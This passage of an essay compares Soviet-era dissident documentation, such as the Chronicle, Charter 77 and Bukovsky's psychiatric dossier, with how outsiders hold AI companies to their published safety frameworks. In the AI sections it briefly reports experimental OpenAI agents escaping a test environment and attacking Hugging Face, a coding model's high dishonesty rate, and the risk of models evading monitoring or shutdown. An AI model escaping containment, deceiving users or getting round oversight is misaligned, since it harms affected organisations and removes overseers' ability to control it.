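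Copying errors are almost no longer a problem, since an AI company employee can copy a test report exactly. Somebody must still first establish what happened and how they know it, and working digitally does not make that easier.

### The trial of Sergei Kovalyov

Investigators trying to convict Kovalyov, one of the Chronicle's editors, put its accuracy to its hardest test. He went on trial in Vilnius, the capital of Soviet Lithuania, on 9 December 1975, charged with anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda. The indictment accused him of reviving the Chronicle, editing issues 28 to 34 and sending them abroad. He refused to discuss who had signed or written any document, but he was willing to discuss whether the reports were true. He said that the Chronicle contained some mistakes, and that he had evidence they were not deliberate.

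The Chronicle's *The Trial of Sergei Kovalyov, December 1975* includes figures that Sakharov gave at a press conference six days after the verdict. The seven issues contained 694 items, of which the investigators had looked into 172. They accepted 89 of these as accurate. Kovalyov had intended to show that another 72 contained no error, and he acknowledged that the remaining 11 might be mistaken. The court examined only seven of the 83 items that the investigators had not accepted.

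Several of the seven concerned psychiatric hospitals and prisons. The Chronicle had reported on the treatment of Leonid Plyushch, a dissident held in a special psychiatric hospital in Dnepropetrovsk. L. A. Lyubarskaya, a doctor from the hospital, answered each of the judge's questions by saying that the staff had done everything according to the rules. Her answer was a judgement about the treatment and could be true even if the Chronicle had described it correctly. Kovalyov asked the court to call Plyushch's wife, but the judge refused. Before the trial, another doctor at the hospital, Bochkovskaya, had given evidence that differed from Lyubarskaya's in some details.

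The court also considered a report about Yakov Khantsis, a prisoner in Kirov. The judge read out testimony in which Khantsis claimed he had been beaten and crippled, put in the punishment cell seven times and then held in solitary confinement. A senior warder named Kaftanyuk answered that the prison had no one-man cells and that nobody could physically endure the punishment cell seven times. An inspection could have settled his first point. His second was only an argument about what a person could endure, and the prison's punishment records would have been better evidence. When Kovalyov asked whether Khantsis had ever been violent, Kaftanyuk said he could not remember.

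The testimony most damaging to the Chronicle probably came from two witnesses who were neither doctors nor warders. Gudas, a bulldozer operator in Lithuania, and N. G. Skvortsova, from Arkhangelsk, each refuted some points in reports from issue 32. The Chronicle's account of the trial acknowledges this but does not specify the points, so readers cannot tell whether they were trivial.

Kovalyov had little chance to respond. The judge disallowed many of his questions, including one about how the health of the dissident Petro Grigorenko had supposedly improved by the time a psychiatric hospital discharged him. The court allowed only one of the witnesses he requested at the start, the former dissident Viktor Krasin. The Chronicle's *Pre-Trial Investigations, September 1975* reports that the head of the Moscow bar had already refused to let either of the two lawyers Kovalyov wanted take the case,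 saying they had no permit for such trials.

A Leningrad lawyer had agreed to defend Kovalyov, but he chose to go without one because he thought his position at the trial would put the lawyer in difficulty. On the second day, guards kept most of the witnesses from returning after a break. Kovalyov declared a hunger strike and refused to take part unless the court readmitted them and let in his friends. The next day the court admitted the witnesses who had asked to return, rejected his other demands and removed him. It heard the prosecutor's closing speech without Kovalyov or a defence lawyer in the room, and sentenced him to seven years in a strict-regime camp and three years of exile. He never presented the evidence he had prepared on the 72 disputed items.

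### What the figures support

Of the 172 items, 52% were accurate if the investigators were right about every item they did not accept, and 94% were accurate if Kovalyov was right about all 72 and the other 11 were mistaken. The trial did not narrow this range, because the court did not examine most of the disputed items and would not hear the other side on the few it did.

There is reason to think the truth lay towards the upper end. The investigators had a motive to reject whatever they could, so their acceptance of 89 items is stronger evidence than praise from a friendly reader. The prosecution had 83 others to choose from and would be expected to take its strongest examples to court, yet according to Sakharov it managed to cast doubt on only one or two minor reports. Sakharov was a friend of the defendant and had been kept out of the courtroom, so his opinion about the seven items deserves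 less weight than his figures. The figures come only from him, probably based on the case file, which Kovalyov had studied for about a month before the trial. No count by the investigators is available to check them against.

The 172 items were also not a random sample. If the investigators picked the reports that looked weakest, the other 522 were probably more accurate. But they may have picked the ones easiest to investigate, such as reports about people they could summon, and left out unverifiable claims about closed institutions. In that case, the unexamined reports could have been less accurate.

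The trial is therefore strong evidence against the official view that the Chronicle was made up of slander, since the Chronicle's enemies confirmed more than half of what they investigated. It is weaker evidence that the error rate was low, and it is no evidence of what the editors left out. A bulletin can report accurately on every trial it covers and still give a misleading picture of the courts if its sources hear only about the worst trials.

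In January 1976 NZPA-Reuter's *Sergei Kovalev Russia denies trial report* described a second, more specific Soviet attack. The First Deputy Minister of Justice, Sukharev, claimed that lists of Soviet prisoners circulating in the West contained "fantastic lies". He complained in particular that one list presented two Nazi collaborators, Ostrovsky and Dudenas, as fighters for democratic rights. The dispatch, as a New Zealand newspaper printed it, gave Kovalyov's sentence as ten years in a camp followed by exile, an error of the kind that the Chronicle used to correct.

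The editors answered in the Chronicle's *Sukharev Polemics, Mar ’76*. Their list had placed Ostrovsky under "War Criminals" and recorded that he had been a minister in the government the Germans set up in Belorussia, so Sukharev's complaint about him was wrong. Listing Dudenas under "Lithuanian National Movement" was harder to defend, but the editors had known only his surname and sentence, and the preface had warned that some of the Lithuanians in that group might have been convicted of collaborating with the Germans.

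If Dudenas had taken part in mass executions, as Sukharev claimed, the heading over his name was wrong and would have misled a reader who skipped the preface. But the warning in the preface made clear that the editors did not claim to know why he was in prison, so the mistake would not show that they had lied. They then broke their own rule on value judgements by accusing Sukharev of deliberately distorting their reports.

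A second account of the trial appeared in the Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania, a samizdat periodical that Kovalyov was accused of using as a source. It agrees with the Moscow account on nearly everything, often sentence by sentence. Two people who had watched the trial separately would hardly have chosen the same details in the same order, so one text probably drew on the other, or both on a common original. Counting them as two independent witnesses would therefore be a mistake. They differ on whether the court made Dr Bochkovskaya's earlier evidence public. The Moscow editors reported that it did, but according to the Lithuanian account the court refused. A reader cannot tell from these texts which is right.

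### Who keeps a record of AI companies?

The nearest equivalents to the Chronicle for AI companies are collections of whistleblowing cases, dossiers by campaigning organisations and the companies' own incident reports. They differ from it, and from each other, in who chooses the material and who could find mistakes.

AIWI searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, six about named people and 16 involving anonymous sources. It chose cases that concerned AI safety or frontier AI companies. AIWI relied on published material such as news articles and records of congressional hearings. It asked the whistleblowers to review its accounts, though not all of them replied, and it did not contact the companies. It invites readers to report errors.

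Because AIWI works from published material, journalists did most of the original checking. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* helps readers judge how solid each case is by describing the insiders behind it. In one case, more than 30 current and former workers described the sexual material involving children that users had requested from xAI's model Grok. In another, a single anonymous source described OpenAI using a version of ChatGPT to look for employees who might have leaked information. AIWI lists three publications for that story, but if they all depended on the same source, they are no more independent than the two samizdat accounts of Kovalyov's trial.

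The best-supported of these cases is probably Reuters's report that an internal Meta policy allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The source was an anonymous employee, but there was also a document of about 200 pages, and Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it. Confirmation by the accused party is strong evidence for the same reason that the KGB investigators' acceptance of the 89 items was.

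AIWI is less restrained than the Chronicle was. One of its headings says that OpenAI "suppressed economic research on AI job displacement", but the summary underneath supports a milder claim, that the company became "more guarded" about publishing unfavourable findings and that at least two researchers quit. AIWI also describes the effect of a story as a "devastating news cycle". In its overview, it attributes six of the 16 anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven about OpenAI and six about xAI. None of this affects whether the underlying reports are true, but the Chronicle's editors would have included this sort of slip in their next list of corrections.

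Two non-profit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files on 18 June 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they called the files the "most comprehensive collection to date" of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* reports that Tyler Johnston had been collecting public information about the company for about a year. The files run to more than 50 pages and draw on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and media reports.

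A sceptical reader can look up a public document such as a company filing and see whether the compilers have described it fairly, which no reader of the Chronicle could do with a prisoner's letter. But a legal complaint contains one party's allegations, so a collection that includes both complaints and company filings needs to make the difference obvious.

The compilers also had a purpose. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that OpenAI's planned restructuring would weaken its legal obligations, and calls the company "an unaccountable Big Tech giant". The Chronicle's editors openly wanted a more democratic country, so having a purpose does not make a record unreliable. But it does give the compilers a reason to leave out facts that favor the company, such as that it later dealt with a concern. It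 is unclear what procedure, if any, they have for correcting mistakes.

OpenAI and Anthropic also published reports in 2026 on incidents involving their own models. In one respect these are better sources than any the dissidents had, because the company holds the logs of what its model did and can interview the staff who were running it. The Soviet equivalent would be a prison publishing its own punishment records. Admitting embarrassing facts is against the company's interest, so the basic facts in a report that embarrasses it are likely to be true.

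A company that reports its own incidents decides which events count, how far back to search and what to publish, and readers have no list of what it left out. If it reports ten incidents, there may have been ten or a hundred. It also decides how to describe the cause, and it has an obvious interest in blaming a configuration error rather than a fault in the model. Outsiders can check some reports, for example if a model enters another organisation's system and that organisation has its own logs. But when everything happened inside the company, nobody else can correct the account unless the company opens its records or an employee discloses them.

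| Record | Who selects | Who checks | How errors are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chronicle | Anonymous editors, from what reached them | The editors, as far as they could | Lists of corrections in later issues |
| AIWI's case studies | AIWI, from publicly known cases | Mainly the original journalists; AIWI asks whistleblowers to review | AIWI invites reports of errors |
| The OpenAI Files | Two watchdog organisations | The compilers; readers can look up the public sources | Unclear |
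| Companies' incident reports | The company | The company; sometimes an outside party with its own logs | By the company, unless others have access to the evidence |

The Chronicle's habits would improve all three modern records with little extra work. A dated list of corrections would let readers see what had changed, and a label on each claim could separate what a document shows from what one person remembers. Unlike the Chronicle's editors, AIWI and the watchdogs can also ask the accused party for its version before they publish. They sometimes have good reason not to ask, since a detailed question can help a company work out who has been talking. That reason is much weaker when a national newspaper has already covered the case.

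These records would still miss the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example. Nobody has yet exploited the model's weak safeguards, so the company has no incident to report, and nothing has appeared in public for AIWI's case studies or the OpenAI Files to collect. AIWI offers confidential advice to such people, but its case studies don't take new evidence. Somebody would first have to establish whether an unpublished report from one frightened person was true, as the Chronicle's editors did with a letter from a camp.

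## Holding an institution to its own published rules

An institution can accept every fact in a report and still reply that it broke no rule. To prevent that reply, dissidents cited rules the state had already accepted. They documented a case in which officials had broken a promise the authorities had published, and sent the complaint to those authorities while also making it public.

Suppose trials are open by law, but guards turn a defendant's friends away. If the friends complain that guards at a named court kept them out of a public hearing on a given date, officials have to deny it, find an exception or let them in. A complaint that the courts are unjust would instead start an argument about politics.

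The method needs a rule that outsiders can read, because nobody can cite a secret instruction against the office that issued it. The complainant must also be able to show the breach, and the authority must stand to lose something by denying it, such as money, reputation or the goodwill of a foreign government. This last condition is the hardest to check beforehand, since complainants rarely know what the authority fears.

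### Charter 77 and the Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, the United States and 32 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe. It was not a treaty and no court could enforce it, but the signatories agreed to publish it in their own countries. In Principle VII they confirmed the "right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". The US Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Human Rights in Czechoslovakia* (1982) opens its collection of Charter 77 documents with that passage.

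Soviet leaders valued the Final Act because they thought it ratified the borders Stalin had imposed on Europe, according to *Charter 77 After 30 Years* (Prečan, Savranskaya and Blanton, 2007). They could not easily disown its human rights provisions while relying on those about borders, so denying a breach might harm their interests.

Czechoslovakia had also signed two United Nations covenants in 1968, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Both came into force in 1976, and that October the state printed them in its official register of laws. The Charter 77 declaration opens by citing this publication. It then goes through the rights in the covenants and describes what happened in practice. For example, people lost their professions because of their opinions, and universities turned away applicants because of their parents' views. The declaration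 also invokes the constitution and the Final Act. It asks for no new rights and offers no political programme.

In their legal opinion of 14 January 1977, the country's senior law officers called the Charter "untrue and grossly slanderous". The leadership was more careful in private. A secret police report from about the start of April 1977 mentions a decision by the Communist Party's Presidium to charge signatories only on other grounds, not merely for signing. The leaders may have wanted to avoid convicting people for quoting the state's own commitments, or they may simply have preferred quieter punishments.

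The signatories then documented the breaches in detail. H. Gordon Skilling, a political scientist who introduced the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe collection, writes that they first planned four major documents, on education, work, belief and expression. The documents were for a Belgrade conference in autumn 1977, where the Helsinki states would review how well they had kept their promises. Over four years the Charter's spokesmen published 28 numbered documents, more than half of them studies of rights the authorities had restricted or denied. In 1982 they also tested Czechoslovak practice against an International Labour Organization convention on discrimination at work.

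The Moscow Helsinki Group had started similar work in May 1976. The physicist Yuri Orlov founded it with ten others, including Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg, who had compiled the White Book. Its first numbered document concerned the prosecution of Mustafa Dzhemilev, a campaigner for the Crimean Tatars. The second dealt with interference in post and telephone calls, and the third with the conditions of prisoners of conscience. The group had issued 195 documents by the time it disbanded in September 1982.

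Orlov's group addressed the governments that had signed the Final Act, not only its own. This was an important improvement on a petition to the Supreme Soviet, which officially went only to the accused party. Moscow had made the same promise to each of the other governments, so each could ask why Moscow had not kept it.

### From a report to a VONS communiqué

VONS applied the method to individuals. Foreign newspapers followed what happened to well-known dissidents, but almost nobody heard about the others. Seventeen people promised in the founding statement of 27 April 1978 to inform both the public and the authorities about such cases, and asked citizens to report them to the committee, preferably in person.

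One of the cases was that of Albert Černý, himself a VONS member, whom police detained in Brno on 26 March 1979. On 27 November the regional court sentenced him to three and a half years for circulating samizdat and for belonging to VONS, which it considered an illegal organisation. VONS communiqué no. 152, "Albert Černý Sentenced", is dated 3 December, six days later.

To write a communiqué, members collected what official papers they could, such as indictments, judgments and records of house searches, along with accounts by the people concerned. VONS had a written guide to preparing reports. The whole committee met to discuss cases, and an editorial commission, whose sessions any member could attend, drafted the text. Two lawyers, Josef Danisz and Ján Čarnogurský, gave legal advice, and the members taught themselves some law.

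Petr Uhl, one of the two main organisers, later recalled that a communiqué soon needed approval from three members, including either him or the other organiser, Václav Benda. Uhl and Benda could also issue one together without asking anyone else. By the time Černý was sentenced, both were in prison, so other members had to take over their role.

A communiqué described the case and how it had developed, gave some details of the person's life, and sometimes reported on their health. VONS followed the legal formalities in addressing its communiqués to the Czechoslovak authorities and called on them to correct the injustice, according to vons.cz's *The Committee for the Defence of the Unjustly Persecuted*. An official could reject a complaint that ignored the formalities without considering its content. VONS also sent reports abroad and published almost all its communiqués in a samizdat bulletin,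 *Information on Charter 77*. The communiqué about Černý appeared in the sixteenth issue of 1979.

VONS issued 1,125 communiqués by the end of 1989. The yearly number fell to 29 in 1982, when the police were pressing the committee hardest, and reached 251 in 1989. These figures measure the committee's persistence, but not how many people the authorities released or compensated as a result. Several communiqués could also concern the same person.

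The committee's own communiqué no. 264, from September 1981, shows how badly an appeal to the law could fail. It reported that police were bursting into flats, searching them illegally and taking things away, and that anybody who pointed out that this was against the law met with cynical mockery. Those policemen lost nothing by denying such searches, even if the same incident might embarrass a Czechoslovak diplomat at the next Helsinki review meeting. A complaint therefore had to reach somebody who cared about that embarrassment.

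### Did appeals to the law help the regime?

Skilling reports that some signatories of the Charter disliked the method because they found many of the documents too legalistic and too far from the pressing problems of daily life. They also thought the need for agreement had weakened some texts. The document on religious freedom, for example, was milder than statements that Catholic and Protestant signatories issued on their own. After a vigorous discussion in 1978, the spokesmen agreed to treat future documents as a basis for debate rather than as the agreed view of all signatories. They then took up subjects such as nuclear accidents, discrimination against Roma and consumers' problems.

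A more fundamental objection was that a person who politely asks a sham parliament to enforce a sham constitution treats both as genuine, and so may help the regime look lawful. Václav Havel, the playwright and Charter spokesman, agreed in his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless* that the law was largely a façade, but argued that the regime could not do without it. Officials used the law to justify their actions to themselves and to each other, so they had to respond somehow when a citizen took it literally. Havel had often seen policemen, prosecutors and judges become anxious to follow procedure when they faced an experienced Chartist or a brave lawyer and knew that the public was watching and had their names.

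Havel's reply is convincing about officials in that position, but less so about the policemen in communiqué no. 264, who were not anxious at all. He claimed only that correct procedure slowed and limited the system, not that it made the system just, and those limits could still help a defendant. Charter 77 cited the constitution to list the ways the state had broken it, so the objection is weaker here than it would be against someone who cited the constitution and then praised the state for having one.

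### Complaints about OpenAI's releases

A developer's safety framework can serve the same purpose as the covenants. It is public, and since January 2026 California law has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, one of the two watchdogs behind the OpenAI Files, compares new releases with these frameworks.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves this level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The safeguards it lists for large-scale internal use of such a model include protections against misalignment, which here means the model causing harm on its own initiative. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI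 appeared to have deployed the model without the required protections.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

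The disputed condition appears in the framework's column explaining the risk, but not in the column listing the required safeguards. Readers would normally expect to find a requirement in the second column, so the Midas Project's reading seems the better one. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because the danger described is that a model could get round OpenAI's monitoring, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to do so. But if OpenAI's reading is right, whether the safeguards applied depended on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure and estimated using proxies.

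The complaint was useful even though OpenAI rejected it. OpenAI has now publicly committed to an interpretation under which any High model that does show long-range autonomy must have the safeguards, and the next complainant can argue from that interpretation.

A second complaint, in September 2026, concerned OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers four kinds of risk, including loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also describes tiers of risk, from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for three releases between June and September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied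 with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Under the exact wording of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI could argue that leaving out the tier broke no promise. The framework commits the company to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and sets out none for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks. OpenAI also promises to publish "details" of its assessments, but not specifically the tier it assigned. The missing section on loss of control is harder to explain, since the framework states that OpenAI currently estimates that risk. OpenAI could answer that complaint by pointing to where it published the details, which need not be in a system card (the safety report that comes with a model).

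A numerical rule leaves less to argue about. Gallagher describes an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher is writing about the Midas Project's own findings and is not a neutral judge, but xAI did not dispute the 71.9% figure.

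None of these replies appears to have harmed the companies much at the time. That may change if a public authority adopts the complaint. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state of California later sued. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The state still has to prove these allegations, but OpenAI must answer them in an independent court, which the signatories of Charter 77 never had.

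### When the company can rewrite the rule

Czechoslovakia could not amend the Helsinki Final Act by itself, because 34 other states had signed it, and it could not rewrite the UN covenants either. It controlled its own criminal code and used the section on subversion against people who cited the covenants. But the covenants did not change, and dissidents could keep quoting them.

A company that writes its own safety framework can change it. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and a committee of the board sees the important ones. OpenAI has committed to publishing those changes, with its reasons, within 30 days, so an outsider could spend almost a month checking a release against a rule that no longer applied.

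Anthropic made such a change in February 2026. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had committed to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, but it dropped this commitment in version 3.0. Somebody who learned that Anthropic was continuing without the required safeguards could have accused it of breaking that commitment before the change, but not afterwards.

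Anthropic had reasons for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, told Gallagher that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

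Karnofsky's point is a serious problem for anyone who relies on published rules, because the more a rule would hurt a company, the stronger the company's motive to misjudge the facts that trigger it. With a milder rule, the company might test more honestly, but an employee would have less to cite when the results were bad.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, saying it would handle persuasion through other policies. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the revision came right before OpenAI released its o3 model. The timing is a reason to compare o3 with the old rules, but it does not show that o3 would have failed them.

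The 2025 text also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Someone who found that OpenAI had weakened a safeguard would therefore have to check these conditions before calling the change a breach.

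OpenAI's rule for its most dangerous models is weaker than it first looks. If a model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High, the 2025 framework tells OpenAI to "halt further development" only until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Midas Project's founder and a lawyer for Encode, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because Astra, its next major model, was close to the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical and required stronger safeguards, and it released Astra that month.

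Although OpenAI appears to have changed a rule just before it would have had to obey it, the company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI could also have ended the halt by specifying the safeguards, which it would then have had to meet. To show a breach, a complainant would need to know when the model became Critical, when OpenAI specified the safeguards, and whether development continued in between. OpenAI's employees may know all of this, but outsiders probably do not.

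Revising a framework doesn't change which rules applied to earlier releases, so complainants should keep a dated copy and cite the version in force at the time. The Midas Project already tracks changes to these policies. Comparing two versions takes no technical training. If a company weakened a rule shortly before a release that would have broken it, the comparison is worth publishing even though no breach took place.

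The closest equivalent to the Helsinki Final Act for AI companies may be the commitments they made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, where the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and adhere to them. No company can rewrite that promise alone, but each chooses its own thresholds, so it could weaken its framework, follow the weaker version and claim to have kept its promise.

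The old objection about legitimacy has more force against AI companies than it had in Prague. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it and kept its fuller policy voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance document, because it was designed to be easy to follow. If critics complain only about breaches, they may help a company with undemanding rules look safe. The Charter's signatories had less of this problem, since the covenants required far more than the Czechoslovak state was willing to give. Critics of an AI company may have to argue both that it broke a rule and that the rule was too weak.

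### What an employee could cite

Some promises in a safety framework are more useful to employees than to outsiders. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees may request and receive a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, within limits for highly sensitive information. An employee like the one in Bullock and Arnold's example could make this request in writing. If the company refused without citing those limits, the employee would have evidence of a breach that anybody could understand.

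If the company agreed, the employee could compare the summary with what the company told the public. OpenAI has committed to publishing its capability evaluations, its reasons for releasing a model and, for models above the High threshold, a description of the safeguards. It may shorten or redact this information, so an omission might prove little, but a published result that contradicted the internal one would be much stronger evidence.

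The framework would help less with the employee's main complaint, that the safeguards are too weak. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its advisory group assesses whether they do, and its leaders can accept or reject the group's advice. An employee who believes both were wrong cannot prove it by quoting the rule, because the dispute is about what counts as "sufficiently" minimizing the risk. The employee would need evidence of how easily an attacker could defeat the safeguards and how much harm could follow.

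## Technical evidence that outsiders cannot judge alone

Evidence about a technical danger can be a document made at the time (such as a test log), a witness's testimony about what happened, or an expert's judgement of what the facts mean. An employee who wants to convince outsiders that a model's safeguards are too weak will usually need all three.

Suppose a log in Bullock and Arnold's example shows that the model produced a usable plan of attack in seven attempts out of ten (the numbers are invented). The company would find the log hard to deny, but it might not record that the testers had only two days or that a manager told them to stop early, so someone who was there would have to say so. Readers would also need experts on power grids to judge whether a plan that worked on a test network would work against a real grid. But if the employee offered only an expert's opinion, the company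 could find another expert who disagreed, and the public could not tell which of them was right.

| | A Soviet psychiatric case | The model with weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The official diagnostic report | The test log |
| Testimony | The patient's account of the interview and the ward | A tester's account of how the test went and what managers said |
| Judgement | A psychiatrist's opinion on whether the report supports the diagnosis | A security specialist's opinion on whether the attack would work outside the laboratory |

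Soviet dissidents faced this problem most clearly when the authorities declared them insane. Anybody could understand that guards had kept a defendant's friends out of a public trial, but judging whether a man had schizophrenia took medical knowledge, and the doctors who had diagnosed him worked in closed institutions.

### Bukovsky's dossier

Western psychiatrists had been hearing since the mid-1960s that the Soviet authorities were putting dissidents in psychiatric hospitals. According to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* (Kosenko and Steger, 2023), the profession began to discuss this only after 1971, when the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled out photocopies of the official diagnoses.

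Bukovsky had been confined in the Serbsky Institute, Moscow's leading centre of forensic psychiatry, and later spent three years in labour camps for organising a demonstration. After his release in January 1970, he sent 150 pages of documents abroad, according to The New York Review of Books, including the reports psychiatrists wrote when they committed six dissidents to hospital. The six included Gorbanevskaya, the Chronicle's first editor, and Petro Grigorenko, a major general turned human rights campaigner. Bukovsky's *Open Letter to Psychiatrists in Five Western Countries* (1971) went with the papers to the United States, England, the Netherlands, Canada and Israel.

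Other dissidents had appealed to foreign psychiatrists without such papers. The Chronicle's *Psychiatric Hospitals, January-February 1971* reported that early in 1971 the Action Group, a Moscow human rights organisation, told these psychiatrists that the official findings were "wholly unconvincing" and accused the experts of a deliberate lack of integrity. A psychiatrist in London could only choose whether to believe this, but with the photocopies could read the Soviet doctors' reasoning and say where it failed.

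Bukovsky also chose a question that the papers could answer. In a request quoted in the Chronicle's *No 22* (1971), he asked psychiatrists only whether the reports contained enough scientific evidence to show both the illnesses they described and the need to isolate the six completely from society. A report could fail that test even if the patient was ill. He did not ask the psychiatrists to certify that the six were healthy, because he knew they could not easily assess a person at a distance.

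Professor Jenner and his colleagues in the psychiatry department at Sheffield University read the six reports and replied that they had "grave doubts about the legitimacy of compulsory treatment" in all six cases. They added that the diagnoses seemed to be based purely on the patients' exercise of their freedoms. This second claim was more serious, but other psychiatrists could check it too, by searching the reports for symptoms other than political acts.

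The dossier's great strength was that its evidence came from the accused doctors' own diagnoses rather than from Bukovsky, whom Soviet officials could call a slanderer. But Bukovsky had chosen the six cases, so they could not show how many other sane people were in psychiatric hospitals. A badly argued diagnosis also could not show whether the doctor was dishonest or incompetent.

A different sort of document could have shown intent, even to readers without psychiatric training. In April 1966 the KGB reported to the party leadership on Valery Tarsis, a writer who had been allowed to travel to Britain. The KGB said it was continuing measures "to further compromise Tarsis as a mentally ill person", according to the text in the Bukovsky Archive's *Deportation or the Madhouse*. But nobody outside the leadership and the KGB could read the report at the time, and the psychiatrists had to work from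 the diagnoses alone.

### Gluzman's report on Grigorenko

In the same year as Bukovsky's letter, Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist in Kiev, and two others challenged Grigorenko's diagnosis. Gluzman had qualified in 1968 and turned down a post at the special psychiatric hospital in Dnepropetrovsk because he knew how it treated dissidents, according to JTA's *Soviet Jewish Psychiatrist Writes of Ordeals in Labor Camp*. Gluzman could not examine Grigorenko, who was in confinement, so the three wrote their opinion in Grigorenko's absence, and it circulated in samizdat.

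A commission of official psychiatrists in Tashkent found the general sane in August 1969, but the Serbsky Institute reached the opposite conclusion that autumn. Gluzman had trained in the same system, so he could address which of these two official Soviet opinions had better support. A Soviet official might tell a professor from Sheffield that he did not understand how Soviet doctors diagnosed schizophrenia, but could not easily say the same to Gluzman.

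The police arrested Gluzman in May 1972 for anti-Soviet agitation, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a strict-regime camp. The authorities had also arrested Bukovsky again, and he joined Gluzman in the camp, where the two wrote a manual for dissidents facing psychiatric confinement. Any other Soviet psychiatrist thinking of giving a second opinion now knew that it might lead to a camp sentence.

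### Why psychiatrists abroad hesitated

The World Psychiatric Association, to which the Soviet society belonged, met in Mexico City in 1971 and made no statement about the accusations. Its executive committee said the Soviet society had not yet had a chance to answer them. That was a fair reason to wait some months, but the association took six years to reach a verdict.

Kosenko and Steger studied the association's minutes and the papers of two West German psychiatrists to find out why. Many Western psychiatrists assumed that some abuse happened in every country and saw the Soviet cases as isolated. Some did not trust the evidence. East and West were also trying to improve relations during détente, and condemning the Soviet psychiatric society would have ended joint research. Walter von Baeyer of Heidelberg, a former vice-president of the association, thought that Germans should not be the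 first to accuse others, given what German psychiatrists had done under the Nazis.

Soviet and Western psychiatrists also had a real scientific disagreement about what counted as schizophrenia. During the 1960s and 1970s, Western psychiatrists were limiting the diagnosis to the most severe forms, while Andrei Snezhnevsky's Moscow school was using it much more broadly. The school's "sluggish schizophrenia" progressed slowly and might show only in indirect signs and small changes of personality. A Soviet doctor could therefore honestly diagnose schizophrenia in someone whom a British doctor would call eccentric. Critics had to show either that the definition was wrong or that doctors had misused it, and the photocopies were more helpful for showing misuse.

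The association's complaints procedure made matters worse. In September 1973, shortly before a conference on schizophrenia in Soviet Armenia and Georgia, the West German psychiatrist Gerd Huber wrote to the association's secretary general, Denis Leigh. He asked Leigh to encourage Western participants to request an international commission to examine the dissidents. Leigh refused, partly because no national society had complained about the Soviet one. The dissidents were accusing their own national society, so they depended on psychiatrists in another country to complain for them. Van Voren, a veteran of the campaign against Soviet psychiatric abuse, adds in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021) that a small group of officially favoured psychiatrists monopolised Soviet contacts with colleagues abroad.

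The Soviet hosts invited the conference's participants to the Serbsky Institute on 15 October 1973. Thirteen Westerners went, looked at the records of six prominent dissidents, and took part in the examination of one man as a "typical case" for the group. The association's executive committee had decided beforehand that its members would go only as observers and not express personal opinions. Another group of participants had warned that nobody could settle such a complex question in a day.

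Despite this caution, Soviet propaganda then spread the story that the visiting Western psychiatrists had confirmed the diagnoses. They had reached no clear conclusion, so they had no joint finding to cite in reply. Leigh distanced the association from the visit in print only in 1975.

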